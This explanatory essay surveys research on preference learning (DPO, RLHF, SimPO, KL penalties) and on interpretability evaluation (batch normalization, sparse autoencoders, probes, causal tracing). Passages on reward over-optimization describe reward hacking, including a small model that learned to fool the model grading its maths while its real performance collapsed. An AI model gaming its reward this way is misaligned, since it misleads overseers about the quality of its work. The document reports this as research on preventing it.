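Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial, note that calculating this optimum requires knowing every possible answer, because Z is a sum over all of them. A language model has far too many. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then searches for a good policy by trial and error. DPO gets rid of Z with algebra instead. Solving the formula for the reward gives

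r(y) = β · log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

The next step needs a model of how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y1 to answer y2 is

σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the rewards differ by 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Zeng and colleagues derive the model by assuming that a person perceives each reward with independent random noise from a particular distribution and picks whichever answer seems better. The model can't describe people who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

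Because only the difference between the rewards matters, log Z drops out. DPO then puts the policy it is training in place of π_opt and looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β · log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β · log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

Researchers call β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the *implicit reward*, because the policy itself defines it. The derivation needs several auxiliary assumptions, and RLHF depends on them in different ways.

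| Assumption | If it is false, DPO | If it is false, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People choose as Bradley–Terry describes | has no correct reward to find | has the same problem, if its reward model uses Bradley–Terry |
| The model can represent the optimum | settles on a compromise that depends on which answers people compared | can still find the best policy the model can represent, if the reward model is accurate |
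| There are enough comparisons, spread over the possible answers | leaves the probabilities of some answers undetermined | may misjudge those answers, but still penalizes the policy for drifting towards them |
| Training reaches the minimum of the loss | stops somewhere else | stops somewhere else, and usually has more settings to get wrong |

### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a case so small that one can check it by hand. There are three possible answers, with rewards 1, 2 and 0, so answer 2 is the best. The policy has a single adjustable number, t, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to

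e^t, e^(−t), 1

Training starts at the reference policy, t = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Raising t makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, so a good method should lower t.

Let β be 10. The implicit reward of answer 1 then exceeds that of answer 3 by exactly 10t. The true difference is 1, so DPO can match people's choices between these two answers only if t = 0.1. Matching their choices between answers 1 and 2 requires 20t = −1, or t = −0.05, and matching those between answers 2 and 3 requires −10t = 2, or t = −0.2. No value of t satisfies all three conditions, so DPO reaches a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs people compared more often.

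| Training data | t | Average reward | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Nearly all between 2 and 3 | −0.200 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| Nearly all between 1 and 2 | −0.050 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Exact optimum of the objective for this policy | −0.053 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

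When nearly all comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, DPO moves t the wrong way. This makes the best answer less likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. Those comparisons contain no information about answer 2, but they still change its probability because the single parameter t controls the probability of every answer. Similarly, the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the data points lie.

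The usual explanations for DPO's shortfall don't apply here, because Gopalan and colleagues assumed unlimited data, choices that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and perfect optimization. The objective is also sound in this case, since its optimum moves t in the right direction. With unlimited data, an accurate reward model followed by exact optimization would reach that optimum even if the comparisons were badly unbalanced. DPO would reach it too if it could set the three probabilities freely, and the average reward would then rise to 1.067.

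If people mostly compared answers 2 and 3, DPO would get a higher average reward than the exact optimum, but it would move so far from the reference policy that the objective would end up lower than before training. Judged by reward alone, DPO would seem to have done very well. Published comparisons usually don't show this kind of drop, because they report accuracy or win rates and leave out the KL penalty.

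Real language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so they can't set every probability freely either. It is less certain whether this causes much of DPO's trouble in practice. Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that adds an adjustable number for each answer in the training data. These numbers can account for the part of people's preferences that the policy can't express.

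The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when they trained it on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. These results are what we would expect if the policy's limits were holding DPO back, although AuxDPO's extra numbers may have helped for some other reason.

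### Rankings that reverse with model size

People often compare DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses, as Xu and colleagues did in a 2024 study. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, objects that the few earlier comparisons covered only two or three methods and often confused differences between algorithms with differences in code. Li did about 240 training runs in a single framework, using Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, and tested them mainly on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

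| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

SimPO is similar to DPO but uses no reference policy. The next section discusses what its success means. SGRPO has the model write several answers to each question during training and reinforces the higher-scoring ones.

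DPO trailed imitation by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led it by 7 points at 7 billion. SimPO went from worst to best among the methods that Li tested at both sizes. The KL-regularized objective was the same throughout, so judging it by DPO's ranking would mean calling it unsuitable for a small model and suitable for a larger one. That might be true, but a simpler explanation is that DPO's success depends on things that change with size.

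Formatting affected some of the scores. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% because its answers rarely had the required format, and it scored 62.9% under a more lenient grader. At 7 billion parameters, strict grading lowered the score of the model that imitated solutions by 3.9 points. Li also trained the largest models with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal, but Li could not test this at 7 billion.

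Li set the weight of SGRPO's KL penalty to zero, so SGRPO was not optimizing the KL-regularized objective. Its 8.9-point lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters therefore can't show that reinforcement learning optimizes that objective better than DPO does. The lead can't show that the objective is bad either, because SGRPO also differed from DPO in learning from fresh answers. SGRPO had almost no lead on MATH, a set of harder problems, where it scored 26.6% and DPO scored 26.5%.

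Li also tried 19 variants of DPO's loss at 1.5 billion parameters and found none that was significantly better than the original. This is weak evidence that the variants perform the same as DPO, because each had only five runs, DPO's own results varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and testing 19 variants at once required a strict significance threshold. If a variant's results varied as much as DPO's, it would have needed a true advantage of about 6 points to have an even chance of passing that threshold. The best variant, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead and did not pass.

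### Why reinforcement learning might do better

Even when reinforcement learning does beat DPO, there are several possible reasons that leave the objective alone. One concerns *coverage*, meaning whether the data include the kinds of answers that the trained policy might give. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B 45% of the time each and answer C 10% of the time, and that people compared only A and B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A to B. These two policies have exactly the same loss:

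| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Far from the reference | 2% | 1% | 97% | 2.10 |

The objective strongly favours the first policy unless C has a very high reward, but the DPO loss does not favour it. A method that samples from its own policy would avoid the second policy, because 97% of its samples would be C and each would receive a large penalty.

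Gopalan and colleagues describe an argument by Song and colleagues that DPO needs a very demanding form of coverage, in which no policy that the model can represent gives any answer more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. Even this coverage isn't enough, because DPO goes wrong in the three-answer example, where the reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third and so no policy can more than triple any of them.

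In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) ran into something like answer C in practice. They trained small language models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of numbers that set a loudspeaker's tone. With a low KL weight, DPO often produced text that was not a valid pair of numbers. The researchers explain that DPO can teach a model to avoid only the bad answers in its fixed training data, so nothing stops the model from drifting into new kinds of malformed text. GRPO, the online method from which SGRPO derives, produced valid pairs every time, even with no KL penalty, because malformed answers received a reward of −1 during training.

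A second explanation is that DPO lacks *on-policy data*, meaning answers that the current policy wrote. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which becomes less relevant as the policy changes. A researcher could test this explanation by keeping the DPO loss and collecting new comparisons during training. Stylianou and colleagues did something similar by training a model with GRPO and then applying DPO to its answers. The combination did better than either method alone. However, they also added the best possible answers to the data when the model had not found them, so the improvement can't be attributed to fresh data alone.

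It may also be easier to judge answers than to write them. Checking a completed sudoku takes much less skill than solving one. If the same is true of answers to ordinary prompts, a reward model could learn what makes an answer good from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning could then find a policy that produces such answers. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so a single model has to learn to judge and to write at the same time. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

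All three explanations could be partly right, and each suggests a repair to the data or the training procedure.

### A condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the optimal policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_opt shows when this is true:

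log(π_opt(y_w)/π_opt(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

If the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the first term on the right outweighs the second, and the optimal policy favours the rejected answer too.

In the first section's example, the optimum raised the good answer's probability only from 1% to 2.7%, which violates the condition. But DPO would find the same policy with enough data. The good answer's reward was higher by 1, so people would choose it 73% of the time, and DPO would raise the good answer's implicit reward until it exceeded the bad answer's by 1. With β at 1, that multiplies the odds of the good answer by e, from 1:99 to about 2.7:99, which again makes its probability 2.7%.

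The algebra behind DPO doesn't depend on which answer the optimal policy makes more likely. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix but maintain that the objectives differ. Their proof starts from the optimal policy and slightly raises the probability of the chosen answer, which lowers the DPO loss. They conclude that the optimal policy does not minimize that loss.

This step works only because the proof leaves out the times when people chose y_l over y_w. If y_w wins every recorded comparison, raising its probability always lowers the loss, whether or not the condition holds. If the reference policy gave each answer 50% of the time, the optimum would give the good answer 73% of the time, which satisfies the condition. DPO would still push it towards 100% if the data contained only wins for the good answer. Including the 27% of choices that went the other way would stop DPO at the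 optimum, whether or not the condition holds.

So the proof reveals a different but real problem. Preference datasets often have just one judgment per pair, so a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by becoming ever more certain about each one. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew without limit. This happens when the assumption that there are enough comparisons fails, and it can happen with any reference policy.

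Their condition is more useful as a criticism of the objective. A developer may well be unhappy with a policy that gives the good answer 2.7% of the time, and in this example perfect RLHF would produce the same policy. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset violated the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with β at 0.1. That sounds alarming, but two details make the figure hard to interpret:

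- The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so long answers are much less probable than short ones. The reference policy may have "favoured" many of the rejected answers just because they were shorter.
- The average difference in reward was only about 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, people would then choose the better answer about 50.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The scores were probably on a different scale from the one the formula requires, and larger differences would have produced fewer violations.

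The researchers also deliberately made the reference policy worse by training it to imitate some of the rejected answers. They compared DPO with their own method, which adds a term to the objective that rewards the policy for favouring chosen answers. When they had used 20% of the data to spoil the reference, DPO beat a standard set of answers 17% of the time and their method did so 28% of the time, after adjusting for length. At 40%, the figures were 16% and 24%. Both methods started from the same spoiled policy, so staying close to a bad reference does look harmful. But a weaker KL penalty might also have helped, so this comparison doesn't show whether the extra term was necessary.

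### Penalties with the wrong gradient

A team that uses reinforcement learning can also fail to optimize the objective it has written down. It can't calculate the KL divergence exactly, because that would mean adding up over all possible answers, so it estimates the divergence from the answers that the policy produces. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimates:

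K1 = log(π/π_ref)

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

Both estimates are right on average. Some programs subtract the estimate from each answer's reward and then reinforce answers according to the result. Others put the estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it. In that case, the gradient, which determines how training changes the policy, can be wrong despite the correct average.

Suppose there are two answers, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the current policy gives answer A with probability p = 0.9. The penalty should push p back towards 0.5. In the table, a positive gradient does this and a negative one pushes p further away. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models on maths problems.

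| Use of the estimate | Average gradient at p = 0.9 | Result for language models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20, the correct value | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable, with lower scores |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, no penalty. Putting K3 in the reward, in this example, rewards the policy for moving away from the reference instead of penalizing it. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, pushes the policy in the right direction but with the wrong strength, and in effect penalizes a different kind of divergence.

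The differences were large enough to mislead someone. With β at 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and about 19% higher on science questions unlike its training problems. A team that put K3 in the reward and saw training collapse might have concluded that KL regularization was a bad idea, when it had actually been optimizing a different objective.

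### When staying close to the reference helps

An objective can have correct gradients and still not be worth optimizing. Even with K1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues found that larger values of β gave lower scores. They trained models on maths problems with known answers, so a program could check each solution. The reward was therefore close to what the developers wanted, and the penalty had little to protect against. Several teams have drawn the same conclusion. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo as having dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

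This is evidence against the objective for that kind of task, regardless of DPO's record. One practical exception is *asynchronous* training, in which the model learns from answers that slightly older versions of it wrote. Large training runs often use this method to save time. Shah and colleagues found that a small KL penalty, with β at 0.005, could prevent such training from becoming unstable. This benefit to the training process would exist even if the reward were perfect.

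The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained policies on one reward model and judged them with a better one. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score on the first model kept rising, while its score on the better model rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization, or *reward hacking* when the policy exploits specific mistakes in the reward. Over-optimization is a good reason to limit how far a policy moves, but not necessarily to do so with a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the results of the same experiment suggested that the penalty may slow training without improving the result.

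How much a KL penalty can help depends on the reward model's mistakes. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among the reference policy's answers. The optimal policy then raises the average quality and the average error by 1/β each, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

That changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the frequency of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. For any β, the factor e^(score/β) then eventually grows faster than the errors become rare, and the optimal policy concentrates on answers that the reward model has greatly overrated. This happens because the KL penalty rises only slowly as an answer gets rarer. If the reference policy gives a worthless answer one time in a million, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence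 of log(1,000,000), or 13.8. With β at 1, this improves the objective if the reward model overrates the answer by much more than 14 points. For an answer a million times rarer still, the divergence only doubles, to 27.6.

This would be a fault in the objective itself. A better algorithm would only find the overrated answers sooner, and a larger β would only mean that an error has to be larger to cause damage. But the argument requires arbitrarily large errors, which a reward model can't make if its scores have an upper limit. Whether the fault matters in practice depends on the errors actual reward models make on very rare answers, and the rarity of those answers makes the errors hard to measure.

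Ackermann and colleagues dealt with unreliable rewards by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They argue that reward hacking often happens at sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer greatly changes its score, and that penalizing large gradients steers training towards flatter regions where the reward is more accurate. In one experiment, a small model learned to fool the model grading its maths, and its real performance collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this. It also did better than a KL penalty with both learned reward models and rule-based rewards. These results are more direct evidence about the KL-regularized objective than comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning, because the researchers compared penalties within reinforcement learning. Their theoretical argument is less secure, because it assumes continuous actions instead of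 words.

Wang and colleagues instead consider many reward functions close to the learned one and try to avoid a policy that would be far from the best under any of them. Their method has no explicit KL penalty, although it can use the KL divergence to set how cautious it is. Its highest score during training, measured by a separate, more trusted reward model, was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. These peak scores don't show how badly each method would do if trained for too long.

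Another option is to keep the KL penalty but change the reference. With *reference resets*, the current policy becomes the new reference at regular intervals, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. Ackermann and colleagues report that resets improved results on a summarization task. Shah and colleagues cite work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

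With exact optimization, resetting the reference would be the same as using a smaller β, so a gain from resets need not count against staying close to a reference. In the example where the good answer starts at 1%, each round with β at 1 multiplies its odds by e. Ten rounds, with a reset after each, raise its probability to 99.6%, the same as a single round with β at 0.1. If resets beat the original penalty but not a well-chosen smaller one, the original penalty was just too strong. If they beat every fixed weight, the benefit must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues propose this second explanation, having found that resets lead to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

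## Successful methods credited to the wrong idea

If resetting the reference policy improves a language model, the improvement alone doesn't show why. Researchers usually publish a method with a reason for expecting it to work, and if it does work, people tend to credit the reason. To find out whether that reason explains the success, researchers have to test it separately from the method.

### Batch normalization

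Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced *batch normalization* in 2015. For each small batch of training examples, it rescales every activation in a layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. Networks train faster and more reliably with it, and within three years most deep learning models used it by default.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization works by reducing *internal covariate shift*. While a network trains, its early layers keep changing, so the distribution of inputs to its later layers keeps changing too. Batch normalization was supposed to stabilize that distribution.

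Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding noise after the normalization step. The noise's mean and variance changed at every training step, which made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one with none.

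This artificial noise may differ from the shift that harms real training, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured the natural shift by checking how much each layer's gradient changed when the layers before it were updated. The gradients changed about as much with batch normalization as without, and sometimes more. Stable inputs therefore seem unnecessary for the method's success, and the method may not provide them.

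They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so a gradient stays reliable over a longer step. Several other normalization methods also made the loss smoother and sped up training, even though they left the inputs less stable. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against the old one, because smoothness and fast training always appeared together. A stricter test would keep the normalization and remove the smoothness. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offered another explanation, that the method lets training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that batch normalization is useful but that its original motivation seems not to be a valid explanation. People kept using the method, since its usefulness had never depended on the explanation.

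### SAEs with random parts

The usual evidence that SAEs find a model's own features is that they score well on standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked how well an SAE scores when part of it is random. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted kinds:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions in the dictionary stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
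- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each entry responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

The interpretability test used two language models. One described an entry based on the texts that activated it most, and the other used that description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the entry. The predictions were right 90% of the time for ordinary SAEs and 87% for the best restricted kind, compared with 50% for guessing.

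The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing here means detecting a property, such as a text's language, from a single entry. The editing test checks whether changing some entries can alter one fact in the model's answers without altering others, for example making the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

| Version | Variation reconstructed | Probing | Editing |
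|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use whichever restricted SAE did best on each test. No single restricted SAE matched the trained SAE on every test. Across all the models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So training helps, but much less than expected if the scores mainly reflected learned features.

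The frozen encoder is the most informative restriction for probing, because a probe uses the entries' activity, which the encoder determines. Entries with random response patterns achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50. The size of the dictionary helps explain this. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but the best match for a given direction among 73,728 random ones would be about 0.09. Choosing the best entry for each property takes advantage of these chance matches.

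The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any entry can reach a given feature's direction exactly is below 1 in 10^315. But an entry that starts perpendicular to a feature can still turn until their cosine similarity is 0.6, far more than expected by chance. When the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows such an entry a similarity of only 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Some of the soft-frozen SAE's success may therefore come from real learning, though the small drop suggests that most of it doesn't.

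These results undermine the scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Counting any probing score above 0.60 as a success would have passed all four SAEs in the table. The results have almost no bearing on superposition, because the researchers varied the SAE but not the language model, so the layer had the same superposition in every row. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

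Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the language model instead in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the two sets of SAEs had similar interpretability scores. They also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the scores reflect some structure, but part of that structure may come from the text rather than from what the model learned.

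A random network can pass on structure in its inputs without learning anything. If a word's vector is a sum of a few feature vectors, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few features along new directions. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify superposition already in their inputs. If so, an SAE that finds readable features in a random network may describe the activations correctly, and the mistake would be to credit those features to the network's training.

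Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, thought the scoring was the problem. SAEs on random networks have many entries that respond to a single word, and these are the easiest to describe. One commenter quoted a 2023 experiment by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, which produced many single-word entries and others that made little sense. Heap and colleagues found a similar difference when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. So a better measure could detect what training adds.

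Other work gives more reasons to distrust the usual scores. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), examined a standard set of SAE tests and advised against using two of them. Even the most reliable of the rest distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between interpretability and success at steering. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

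### Random labels and random features

Researchers had faced the same problem with probes some years earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe with 97% accuracy could have found grammatical information in the activations, or it could have memorized each word's usual part of speech.

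Hewitt and Liang therefore created *control tasks*. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the tag for each word. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task the probe's *selectivity*.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
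|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were equally good at the real task, but the largest could learn random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

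Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing that would make the random tags easier to learn, but the tags depend on the word's identity, which activations usually encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% of random tags right and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was selective. A high control score can reflect how clearly the activations identify each word as well as how much the probe can memorize.

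Even a probe that passes such a control may not show that a network has learned to represent a property linearly. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a weighted sum of enough random non-linear functions of an input can approximate almost any smooth property of that input, so a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

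They suggest also running the prediction backwards. A probe predicts a set of factors z, such as the positions of objects in a picture, from the activation x. *Reverse predictivity* measures how much of the activation the factors can predict:

reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖x − W·z − μ‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants, and x̄ is the average activation. The score is 1 if the activation is a linear function of the factors and 0 if the factors don't help predict it linearly.

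Suppose there is one factor, z, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the activation is (z, 3z²). A probe can read z perfectly from the first number. The second number has a variance of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for the first, and no linear function of z predicts it better than its average does. So the reverse R² is 0.33/1.13, or 0.29. The probe's perfect score doesn't show that the activations lie on a curve.

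Kutluozen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with two known factors. They passed the factors through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small non-linear network with 1,024 outputs. They left the weights of some networks random and trained others to make the two factors readable with a weighted sum.

| Network | Forward R² (the usual probe) | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
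| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The usual probe could not distinguish the three. The penalty made a difference because reading a factor from a faint signal takes large weights, so penalizing large weights favored a strong signal.

A low reverse score doesn't refute linear representation in the sense that a representation is a sum of feature vectors. If a layer stores 100 independent features at right angles, with equal variance, each one accounts for only 1% of the variation, even though the representation is exactly linear. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare the score with a ceiling, the largest share of variation that the same number of directions could account for. In this example the ceiling is also 1%, so each feature reaches it. Features that have little variance or lie on a curve can still score far below the ceiling.

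They propose two other tests. Spectral concentration measures the extent to which the directions of greatest variation in the activations are linear functions of the factors. The transfer test trains a probe under one condition and evaluates it under another.

The researchers applied all three to DINOv3, an image model, using cartoon scenes with known object positions. The usual probe had an R² of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on a copy with random weights, though tuning the probe's settings for that copy raised the latter to 0.66. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one, or 35% and 5% of their ceilings. Spectral concentration also favored the trained model. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Training had evidently produced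 structure that held up across styles, although the positions were far from dominating the representation.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Like a probe, an intervention can succeed for reasons other than the one that inspired it. It can still seem to answer questions that a probe can't, because it changes the model's behavior.

*Causal tracing* is a method for finding where a language model stores a fact. GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" 92% of the time. If researchers add noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, to see which layers restore the answer. Causal tracing led to ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of a single layer, normally layer 6 in GPT-J. ROME works very well, which seemed to confirm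 that the facts were stored around that layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing for 652 individual facts. Tracing placed many of the facts well outside the layers that people usually edit, yet editing those facts still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

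ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, on a scale where a perfect edit scores 100%. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is hardly evidence that the fact was stored there. But tracing could be right about where the fact is stored, because an edit in one layer might override a fact stored in another. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study where a model stores information.

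Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that a null baseline can mislead. They used probes to choose the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. (Attention heads move information between words.) A standard edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often did almost nothing. The difference was highly significant, so the chosen heads seemed special.

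Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to matching a model retrained across all its heads. The same was true of 5 of 24 single heads picked at random, none of which had high probe accuracy. The earlier baseline had failed because the edits were poor, not because the heads were unrelated to truthfulness. The chosen heads still kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

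Newer results suggest that the link between tracing and editing varies from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing results correlated with editing success at 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the weaker correlation in Dream probably isn't due to a peculiarity of tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence's wording.

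### Preference learning without a reference policy

When DPO improves a model, one possible explanation is that the KL penalty kept the policy close to a sensible reference. SimPO provides a partial check, because its loss has no reference policy:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l) − γ )

Here |y| is the length of an answer, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that the loss ranks answers by their average log-probability per word, which is closer to how the model generates text. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it consistently outperformed existing approaches. In Li's experiments, the method beat DPO only on the largest model.

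A loss much like DPO's can do well without an explicit pull towards a competent reference policy. DPO's good results therefore don't show that this pull is what makes it work. The preference data, the comparison of chosen with rejected answers, or a good starting model might be enough.

But SimPO doesn't remove the KL term entirely. If all answers have the same length and γ is zero, its loss is the DPO loss with a rescaled β and a reference policy that makes every answer equally likely. In the earlier example with β at 1, DPO raised the good answer's probability from 1% to only 2.7%. SimPO would raise it to 73%, the rate at which people preferred it, because its loss doesn't depend on the answer's initial probability. SimPO's success is therefore evidence that the loss doesn't need a competent reference, but not evidence against every kind of KL regularization.

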